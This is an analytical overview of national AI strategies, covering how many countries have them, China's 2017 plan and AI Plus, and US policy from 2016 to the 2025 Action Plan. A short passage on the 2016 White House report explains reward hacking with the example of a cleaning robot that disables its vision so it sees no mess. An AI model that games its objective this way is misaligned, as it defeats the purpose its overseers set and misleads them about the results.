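# National AI strategies since 2017: goals, money, coordination and safety

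## What a national AI strategy is and how the idea spread

A national AI strategy is a published government document that deals only with artificial intelligence (AI) and covers a whole country. Governments use it to state their goals for the technology, assign tasks to ministries and agencies, and signal their priorities. Some governments call it an "action plan", "initiative" or "roadmap" instead. Canada, China and Finland published the earliest ones in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 countries with a strategy by the end of 2025.

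Unlike a law or a budget, a national AI strategy does not by itself create legal obligations or provide money. Nobody can normally take a government to court for missing a strategy's target, and a new government can drop the strategy without repealing anything. A strategy may announce funding, but a legislature or finance ministry still has to provide it. AI laws are much rarer than AI strategies. The consultancy Oxera (2026), which maps AI policy in Europe, found that few European countries had passed AI legislation of their own beyond the European Union's AI Act.

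Strategies as different as China's and Canada's can be compared by asking what the government wants from AI, what money backs the plan, who has to make separate ministries carry it out, and how far the plan deals with safety.

The goals of a national AI strategy are usually easy to find in its text, but the funding is harder to find. In *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) noted that governments do not always state their yearly budgets for AI research, and that no comprehensive method existed for comparing this spending across countries.

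A strategy's coordination mechanism is the office, committee or minister in charge of carrying it out. Estonia left its strategy to the existing economic affairs ministry, France ran its strategy from the prime minister's office, and Singapore created a new National AI Office. Many governments also appoint a council of outside experts, which can advise ministries but usually has no power over them.

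AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems that fail, that people misuse or that escape human control. It is narrower than AI ethics, which also covers privacy, fairness and transparency. Nearly all national strategies mention ethics, but that does not necessarily mean they address safety.

### Counting strategies

Faveri and Bhasin searched for the AI strategies of 205 states, including some that are not members of the United Nations. They counted a document only if it was strictly about AI and broad enough to cover the entire country. This excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department. By these criteria, 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 strategies were in progress.

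The last figure is probably only a good approximation. The study's appendix lists 93 countries, including ten whose strategy documents the authors could not obtain. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) cites a figure of more than 94 countries as early as April 2024, but it covers countries that "have created or are implementing" a strategy, which is a looser test.

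Sources also disagree about individual countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists Mexico and South Africa as still drafting their strategies, whereas Faveri and Bhasin count both as finished. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) found a strategy or equivalent document for Mexico but none for South Africa.

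Definitions also explain why most accounts credit Canada with the first national AI strategy, although the United States published a plan for AI research in 2016. The American plan dealt with federally funded research. Pelissari and colleagues describe Canada's 2017 strategy as the first meant to guide AI policy priorities for a whole country. The distinction is rather small, since the same researchers give Canada's main priority as academic excellence.

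The OECD keeps the best-known public database of AI policies, OECD.AI. Officials in each country report their own entries and are invited to update them twice a year. The OECD (2024) defines a national AI strategy as a government-wide initiative that aims to steer "trustworthy AI development and deployment" comprehensively. In January 2024, the database listed 41 such strategies among some 850 initiatives from the governments that had signed up to the OECD's AI principles.

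By another definition, however, strategies were the most common instrument in the database. Aaronson (2022), a scholar of trade and technology policy at George Washington University, counted any planning document from a government body as a strategy, so one country could have several. She sorted the 780 usable entries of mid-2022 by type and found 174 strategies, ahead of 134 funded programmes and 82 new government bodies.

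It is uncertain whether strategies still lead on Aaronson's definition. The OECD has since replaced the database with a larger one, which covers more than 1,300 initiatives according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Of 20 entries on the front page of *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* in 2026, only one was a national AI strategy, Canada's from June 2026. Most of the rest were guidelines or individual tools, such as Turkish software for marking open-ended exam questions. The front page is not a representative sample, but strategies may well have lost their lead as governments began to report the individual tools they use.

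### How the idea spread

A fairly small group of technologically advanced states wrote most of the early strategies. Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed the first adopters in 2018, and more of the documents that Faveri and Bhasin analysed date from 2019 than from any other year. In 2024, by contrast, Stanford HAI found that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica, while richer countries have mostly been consolidating their existing strategies.

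Imitation is one likely reason the strategies are similar. Faveri and Bhasin argue that later governments adopted the first movers' vocabulary. They see the clearest case in Africa, where national strategies stay close to the African Union's continental one, and suspect that governments with few AI specialists use the regional text as a template. Stanford HAI also cites technical assistance from abroad. As Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge, these explanations are untested, and governments facing the same technology at the same time might also have written similar plans independently.

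More recent strategies put more weight on AI sovereignty, a state's ability to develop, run and govern AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Much of the effort goes into compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI systems. Stanford HAI reports that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44 between 2018 and 2025. By 2025, Latin America and the Caribbean had 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3, and South Asia 2. These figures cover only large clusters for training advanced models, so they understate the computing power available to a country.

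Even when the machines are located within a country, its independence may be partial. Stanford HAI points to the country partnerships of the American company OpenAI, whose Stargate data-centre project now extends to the United Arab Emirates, India and Norway among others, and to the "AI factories" that the American chip designer Nvidia builds with local telecommunications firms. Governments present such facilities as national infrastructure, but the facilities still rely on a foreign supplier for their most important parts. This limited sovereignty is perhaps the only kind most countries can afford.

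### What the documents contain

Faveri and Bhasin also analysed the text of 74 national strategies. They read the documents and built a codebook from the patterns they noticed, grouping the codes into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve it) and principles (what it promises to respect). They then reread each document, copied out the passages that matched a code, and marked each code 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, mentions new university courses in AI, which counted towards the code for training highly skilled workers.

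Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74 documents, and ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming an AI leader in 59, though some countries aim to lead only in their own region.

The strategies agree less on other points. Human rights appear as a goal in 23 strategies and national security in 15, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. The security figure probably understates governments' interest, since many deal with military AI in separate defence documents. Strategies that don't list human rights as a goal may still mention them, because the codebook has a separate code for rights as a principle.

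These totals are limited because each code records only that a strategy mentions a topic, not how much weight the topic gets. One sentence on ethics counts the same as a chapter with a budget and a regulator, so the 68 shows that governments feel obliged to bring up ethics but gives little evidence of what they will do. Faveri and Bhasin themselves warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without commitments to match.

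The sample is also limited to texts in English. The authors write that this excluded 11 strategies, but their appendix lists the documents of 20 countries, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia, as being in other languages. Updated strategies count separately, so a government that frequently revises its plan has more influence on the totals. The yearly numbers are small and uneven (3 documents from 2017, 18 from 2019), so the study's claim that strategies have grown more alike over time is less well supported than its totals.

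The codebook has three codes on safety, all of them general. One is an approach, "Ensure Safety and Security". The other two are principles, "Safe and Responsible AI" and a regulatory framework that "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Each combines safety with another concern, and Faveri and Bhasin give no totals for them in their discussion of the results. No code covers catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI systems.

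Because the codes came from the documents, this gap suggests that few strategies discussed such risks at length. Some may have done so, however, and the coders may have filed those passages under broader headings. Faveri and Bhasin recommend that future work add codes for AI safety frameworks, which they see becoming more common in newer strategies.

### Some other adopters

Governments have used similar language but wanted rather different things. The table gives the main aim and one distinctive feature for several lesser-known adopters. "By" marks the latest possible date where the sources do not give the year.

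| Adopter | Year | Main aim | Distinctive feature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2017 | Education, and AI services in public administration | Sets performance indicators, which is rare | Pelissari and colleagues |
| Germany | 2018 | Technological sovereignty | No strong focus on particular economic sectors | Pelissari and colleagues; Galindo and colleagues |
| South Korea | By 2021 | Skills | Sets performance indicators or milestones | Pelissari and colleagues |
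| Brazil | By 2021 | Ethical development of AI with wide social and economic benefit | A public observatory, launched in 2024, to monitor progress | Pelissari and colleagues |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Between 2018 and 2024 | A less oil-dependent economy and better public services | Ethical principles in place of binding rules | Albous and colleagues |
| African Union | By 2025 | Growth and solutions to social problems | A regional text that national strategies follow closely | Faveri and Bhasin |

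The Gulf states rely heavily on AI strategies in place of law, an approach Albous and colleagues call "soft regulation". It lets governments move quickly and adapt rules to local conditions, but it leaves unclear who would enforce the ethical principles if a company or ministry ignored them.

### Published intent and actual delivery

Counts of national AI strategies show only how many have been published. Stanford HAI says readers should take its own map of strategies, which draws on data from the think tank Oxford Insights, as a measure of policy intent and not of progress.

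Oxford Insights also publishes a yearly Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks 195 countries. The index measures more than written policy, with separate scores for areas such as infrastructure and public-sector adoption. A country's score for "policy capacity" can diverge from its other scores. In the 2025 edition, Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, the same as the United Kingdom, but ranked 51st overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Türkiye scored 77 for policy capacity, although Shiraliyeva (2026), in *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking*, wrote that national commitments from several years earlier "remain unfulfilled".

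Evaluations would be better evidence, but there are very few. Aaronson looked for them for the final version of her study, *Building Trust in AI* (2023), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Governments had described 48 of their OECD.AI entries as evaluated, but she could find only four evaluations. Of the other entries, 27 had no link and eight linked to reports that did not test whether the programme had met its aims.

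OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to judge them. That is a fair point about the new programmes, but Aaronson noted that some had begun decades earlier. In 2024 the OECD still called monitoring and evaluation mechanisms "rare".

Part of the difficulty is how governments write the documents. Pelissari and colleagues found that most strategies are aspirational and don't explain how to implement them or track their implementation. Within the European Union, only Finland, France and Hungary had set performance indicators. Some plans elsewhere also set them, including Argentina's 2019 plan, which defined more than 70, but indicators are useful only if someone keeps collecting the data. Finding out what a strategy changed usually means piecing together evidence from each country's budgets, staffing and later official reviews.

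## China: the 2017 plan, its targets and what followed

China is a useful first case for that kind of evidence because its strategy sets numerical targets with dates. The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (here "the 2017 plan") on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The plan has three deadlines.

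| By | Overall aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
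| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The core AI industry is roughly the firms whose main product is AI, as distinct from industries that use it. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, called the line between them "fuzzy" in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He found the best guide in an earlier government plan, which put deep-learning research, chips and computer vision in the core, and smart vehicles, wearables and robots outside it. He also pointed out that the targets are for gross output, which includes sales to other firms as well as to final users, so a chip that an AI company buys and builds into a product can be counted twice.

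The market research firm iiMedia expected the industry's output to reach about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the State Council's 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years.

The plan organises research as "1+N". The "1" is a new national megaproject on basic theory and shared technologies, such as human-machine collaboration and the control of unmanned vehicles. The "N" stands for other state programmes, in fields such as chips, brain science and quantum computing, which were to give AI more weight. Much of the research effort therefore came from programmes that already existed. The chapter on resources gives no total for spending and leaves the dominant role in funding to the market.

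The State Council put an existing high-level group on science reform in overall charge. It gave the daily work to a new AI Plan Implementation Office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. An AI Strategy Advisory Committee was to study long-term questions and assess major policy decisions.

The 2017 plan did not settle who ran AI policy. An earlier plan had given the job to four agencies. Ding noticed that the 2017 plan mentioned only one of them, the science ministry, and read this as a sign of infighting. By the time the implementation office opened, 15 agencies had a part in it. In December 2017 the industry ministry published its own action plan for 2018–2020, which turned general goals into product specifications. By 2020, for example, Chinese speech recognition was to reach 96% average accuracy, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85% (English version by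 Triolo and Kania, 2018, in *Translation*).

### Local governments, funds and firms

*China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese technology plans of this type as "call-and-response". The leadership signals that a technology is a priority, and local officials learn that doing almost anything about it will help their careers. Companies and investors then rush in to get the subsidies.

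In 2018, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, collected examples of local AI spending. Police in one Beijing district had spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software for their cameras. A development zone in Nanjing had put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful individually but together sped up the industry's growth.

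Much of the public money moves through government guidance funds, which local governments and state-owned companies set up to invest in favoured industries. Ding reported that these funds aimed to raise 3.3 trillion yuan in 2016, while private funds raised 2.2 trillion. He also reported that none of the 911 guidance funds had yet sold its holdings at a profit.

In a July 2025 paper, the Carnegie Endowment dates the government's venture capital system to 2005 and concludes that the 2017 plan redirected existing funding mechanisms towards AI rather than creating new ones. The state funds had the advantage of reaching inland provinces, where private investors were scarce. Companies were the other big source of money. Alibaba announced $15 billion of research spending in October 2017. A month later, the science ministry chose Alibaba to lead a national platform for smart cities, Baidu for self-driving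 cars, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlyTek for voice technology.

The provinces carried out the parts of the plan that suited them. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), gathered 580 provincial policy documents on AI. The national plan mentions national security eight times, while the provincial AI plans mention it four times in total. Provincial officials wrote mainly about local growth, and officials in Anhui cited competition from other provinces as a main reason for having a plan.

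The provinces' 2020 targets for core AI also add up to 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target, although only about half the provinces set figures. Beijing alone accounts for 112 billion. The sum is rough because Khanal and colleagues had to work backwards from later years for several provinces, and Shanghai used its own category ("important AI industry"). Even so, the provinces and the national government were probably not all measuring the same thing.

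### Ding's myths and his index

Ding wrote his 2018 report partly to correct four myths. One was that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. Tianjin, for instance, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before it. Another was that China's approach was monolithic and top-down. In fact, ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. The other two were that China was winning an AI arms race and that hardly anyone there discussed AI ethics or safety.

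To test the claim about winning, Ding built an AI Potential Index. He divided AI development into four drivers and found one or more measurable proxies for each. He expressed each country's figure as a percentage of the world total, averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

| Driver | Proxies | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
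| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial ecosystem | AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| AI Potential Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China therefore scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. Ding presented the index as a first attempt, and some of its proxies are weak. For example, a count of phone users doesn't measure the quality of the data or who can use it. The commercial score depends heavily on the year chosen, since China's share of global start-up funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

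The index is more useful for testing arguments. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that data mattered most and that China's lead in it would outweigh its other deficits. For China's total to equal the American one, data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each other driver. If data counts *w* times as much, China's weighted total is 20*w* + 48.5, where 48.5 is the sum of its other three scores, and the American total is 5.5*w* + 124.6. The two are equal when 14.5*w* = 76.1.

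Ding wrote "over four times", which is correct but less precise than it could be. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and found that the totals matched at *x* = 2.29. Because he had multiplied and divided by more than two, he concluded that the ratio was more than four. The exact ratio is *x* squared, which is again 5.2. On these scores, Lu's view holds only if data matters more than the other three drivers combined.

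Ding's later paper, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, matters most in the long run, and that China is weaker at this than at invention. Ding sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose economic benefits come mostly from its use in other industries. His historical example is the United States, which he thinks overtook its rivals between 1870 and 1914 by spreading machine tools across almost all of its industry, not by dominating new sectors such as chemicals.

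According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Chinese firms' adoption of cloud computing in 2018 was less than half the American rate. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and fewer research papers written jointly by universities and companies.

Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT and concerns older technologies, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Ding also acknowledges that the gap is not unique to China. A newer figure is more favourable. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced in March 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers above a modest size had adopted AI. But "adopted" might cover anything from one trial project to a rebuilt production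 line.

In late 2026 American companies still have the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China leads in open models, which anyone can download and run, and Xinhua reports that its open models were downloaded more than any other country's over the previous year. Hardware is still a weakness, as it was in Ding's index. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that a shortage of advanced chips might be delaying the next model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had matched leading American systems that January.

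### Did the plan cause the growth?

Li also put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and above the target for 2030.

There are several reasons not to credit the plan with this. The category is loose enough for the total to grow when existing businesses are relabelled as AI. iiMedia's estimate for 2016 was 10 billion yuan, so the new figure implies growth of about 70% a year for nine years, some of which probably comes from counting more kinds of firms. The new figure also comes from the ministry responsible for developing the industry, which has an interest in a high number. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, a retrospective by the project that translated the plan, suggests that the plan's drafters might themselves call their targets "educated guesses", in which case beating them would prove little.

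The bigger problem is that nobody can observe how AI in China would have developed without the plan. AI businesses have grown in many countries, particularly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so some of China's growth might have happened anyway. Comparing provinces with and without their own AI plans does not help much. Seven provinces and regions still had no such plan in May 2023, but they include Tibet and Ningxia, which would probably have lagged regardless. Beijing, one of the country's main AI hubs, was the last of the others to issue one. The surge in start-up funding in 2017 is also weak evidence of the national plan's effect, since that plan came out more than halfway through the year.

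Sheehan accepts that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from existing momentum, but he believes the 2017 plan had a real effect, based on conversations with entrepreneurs, investors and students at the time. In *Full Stack*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues expect industrial policy to speed up Chinese AI, particularly through support for research, talent, applications and subsidised compute. This is a forecast about a wider set of policies, so it doesn't settle what the 2017 plan achieved.

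According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Chinese leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel confident. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Any estimate of how much the state helped Chinese AI would have to subtract the harm done by that crackdown, including the loss of investors it frightened off.

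### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council issued the main follow-up to the 2017 plan, a plan for an "AI Plus" initiative. The name recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign to bring traditional businesses online. AI Plus covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

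It is unclear what these targets are percentages of. Geopolitechs takes the 2027 target to mean 70% of people. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes the 2030 target to mean large parts of the economy. The State Council's list of new-generation terminals includes phones and computers with built-in AI, so the government might reach 90% largely because people replace their old phones. Sheehan thinks the vagueness matters little because the targets are mainly meant to send a signal.

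He is less sure that anyone can afford to respond to it. Income from land sales, which used to pay for local projects, has fallen. Private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while investment elsewhere rose sharply. Many investors also remember the crackdown. Singer, also at the Carnegie Endowment, expects China to miss its aims mainly because it lacks patient investors. He argues that payment and delivery apps already worked when Internet Plus began, whereas a hospital may need years of development before AI fits its procedures and regulations.

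However, Sheehan points out that the richest cities, where AI Plus would start, have suffered least from the cash shortage. The Carnegie Endowment adds that free, capable models such as DeepSeek's spare each province the cost of training its own. The central government has also put in some money, including an $8.4 billion AI fund launched in January 2025, according to WMAL (2025), an American radio station summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report.

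The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for full implementation of AI Plus. The government's 2026 work report includes large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and new, very large computing clusters.

### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

AI Plus revived a dispute about whether China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. Similarly, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) expects a long competition to spread the use of AI rather than a sprint to AGI. Sheehan notes that the AI Plus document does not cite AGI as the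 driver of the changes it describes and puts fairly little emphasis on the most advanced models.

Johnson (2025) disagrees that a stress on applications shows indifference to AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, he argues that the Party treats advanced research and diffusion as two halves of one policy. His best evidence is local. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a dedicated AGI institute in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own AGI programme in 2025.

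Johnson's evidence about the central government is weaker. He traces the goal back to the 2017 plan, citing the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Creemers and colleagues translated the same phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The Chinese word *tongyong* can mean "general" or "common", so *tongyong* AI may mean human-level machines or just software with many uses. Johnson also counts the AI Plus targets for agents as targets for "applied AGI", although they measure how widely people use a product, not how capable it is.

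The local programmes show that parts of the Chinese state are paying for AGI research, and Sheehan agrees that a larger hidden effort can't be ruled out. But the published national documents give much more space to applications, and most of the officials who follow them will probably put their effort there.

### Safety promises

The 2017 plan committed the government to "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI development. It called for China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. (The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security".) The State Council also called for systems to trace responsibility for harm, methods for testing AI products, and early warning of security problems. It told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

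Ding noted in 2018 that the government had given no further specifics. But he found Chinese researchers who took the subject seriously, including a group at Tencent and a state institute who called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. In 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published non-binding principles for "responsible AI", including that AI should be secure and controllable.

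The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the binding rules, which dealt mostly with content. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, and deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. Developers file their services with the regulator, which recorded 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The regulator also tests how models answer politically sensitive questions. By 2025 China had a working system for assessing and controlling AI, but its main purpose was censorship, which has little to do with AI safety.

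China's diplomatic documents are broader, and deal more with what China wants from other governments than with what it requires of its own developers. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports testing based on levels of risk and calls for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025 the government released an action plan on global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai. The AI Plus document likewise backs a leading role for the United Nations and promises help for poorer countries.

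The Carnegie Endowment sees growing concern within China about the most advanced systems. The Party called for an AI safety supervision system at a meeting in July 2024, and Xi Jinping later warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks. Around the start of 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those that international firms had made in Seoul. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, followed a few weeks later, apparently with government support. The company commitments are voluntary, however, and as of mid-2025 the binding rules for Chinese developers still mainly covered the content their models were allowed to produce.

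## The United States: from the 2016 reports to the 2025 Action Plan

American AI strategy has changed with every president since 2016, though several offices and research programmes have outlasted the administrations that created them. The Obama administration published three documents in its last months. The broadest, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. It was published in October with a research and development plan, and a report on automation followed in December.

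The council expected AGI to be at least decades away. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument works for research, which is useful either way, but is weaker for measures such as testing models before release, which take developers time and are much more valuable if severe risks are close.

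The council quoted five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper. One is reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for a mess-free room might disable its vision so that it finds no mess. The council wanted AI developers to learn from the engineers of aircraft, power plants and bridges, who have long experience of showing that a system is safe.

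It also recommended that officials watch for signs that AGI was approaching. Researchers had suggested several, including a single method that could do jobs that used to require different methods, and learning that carries over from one task to another, such as from translating Spanish to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models arguably showed both signs within seven years.

Even people worried about superintelligence liked the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep such systems safe, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the government had acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research.

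According to TOP500's *White House Frames AI Policy*, the December report on jobs predicted that AI would replace human labour in sectors such as transport, healthcare and finance, but would also make workers more productive.

### Coordination by law

China's 2017 plan added to the pressure for an American response, and in February 2019 the first Trump administration issued Executive Order 13859. Trump told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to open more government data and computing power to researchers, but the order provided no new money.

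The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, put the coordination of federal AI work into statute, which a later president could not revoke by executive order. Congress set up a National AI Initiative Office within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), required a committee of agencies to plan research together, and created a National AI Advisory Committee of outside experts. It also called for a task force to design a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. The Act authorised about $6 billion over five years, which allowed later budgets to include the money but did not guarantee it.

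The research programmes have lasted better than the offices. The task force finished its work in 2023, and a pilot of the research resource began in 2024 and has continued under the second Trump administration. In 2025 the administration also gave work to an AI subcommittee that dates from May 2016. But the administration's main strategy document has no tasks for the Initiative Office or the Advisory Committee, so they probably have little influence now, though the act still provides for them. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a January 2026 hearing meant to help prepare a renewal of the act.

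Later administrations also kept the research plan, with changes. AAAI (2018), the largest society of AI researchers, called the 2016 version a significant document for setting federal priorities. One of its seven strategies covered safety and security, including research on how to keep control of systems that rewrite their own software. The 2019 version kept that text and added material on robustness and on attacks against AI systems. In 2023 the Biden administration added existential risk from AGI to the long-term dangers listed. These plans only guide federal research and don't require companies to do anything.

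In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

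### The Action Plan

The second Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan has three pillars. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, archives the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Pillar | Main measures | Examples of who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI innovation | Less regulation, open models, faster adoption, research | The White House budget office finds rules to repeal; the Defense Department's research agency runs an interpretability programme |
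| Build American AI infrastructure | Faster permits for data centres, a larger power grid, domestic chipmaking, training for electricians and other trades | Agencies with large landholdings identify building sites; the Department of Homeland Security sets up a centre for sharing information on AI threats |
| Lead in international AI diplomacy and security | Exports of American AI, tighter controls on chips, tests for national security risks | The Commerce Department collects proposals for export packages; CAISI evaluates the most advanced models |

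Most of the recommendations name a lead agency, which makes it easier to tell later who failed to act. But no single office is in charge of the whole plan, and the recommendations have no deadlines or budgets. Agencies are mostly expected to rely on existing programmes. Retraining for displaced workers, for instance, depends on "available discretionary funding".

The 2025 Action Plan uses money most clearly as a threat to states. Agencies that fund AI projects are to give less to states whose AI rules might make the funding less effective. Congress had just dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that the administration was now seeking a similar effect through funding.

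The plan has more substance on safety than its title suggests. The administration accepted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It called for a research programme on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust against deliberate attacks. It justified this largely on military grounds, since commanders can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

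CAISI is to test frontier models, the most advanced ones, for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It is to do this with developers, but the plan does not require them to take part. CAISI also has a role in more than a dozen other recommendations, from evaluating Chinese models for censorship to work on standards for secure data centres. Without a budget figure, it is hard to say how much of this it could do well.

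The biosecurity section is the strictest. It would require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The administration wanted to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary assurances. The plan's account of national security risks does not include loss of human control over AI.

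### Reception

Companies praised the plan in a White House collection of endorsements, which naturally leaves out critics. In the collection, archived by the American Presidency Project, the head of the software firm Box called the plan "quite strong".

Groups concerned with AI risk also liked much of the plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the sections on frontier-model testing and interpretability. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* judged that many provisions had support in both parties. It expected more division over the limits on state funding and over a rule that the government should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, pointed out that a model's apparent politics often come from its training data rather than the developer's decisions, which will make the rule hard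 to apply.

AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomed the deregulation, but its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" in the government's plan. The plan has a section on interpretability, so this is a complaint that the government should do more.

### The money in proportion

Federal agencies awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put 14 times that total, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025 alone. The federal figure is probably too low because public contract records omit classified work, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

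A small share can still matter if it funds work that companies neglect. The National Science and Technology Council argued this in 2016, when the government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. A company that funds basic research pays the full cost but shares the benefits with its competitors. The council cited economic studies suggesting that research spending in general was only a quarter to a half of the best level for economic growth. Interpretability and safety testing may well be underfunded for the same reason.

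### Orders since the plan

The government page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists several executive orders that followed. The Genesis Mission, launched on 24 November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one research platform. Unlike the Action Plan, it has deadlines, including 270 days for the department to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

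On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and required the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework that would override many of them.

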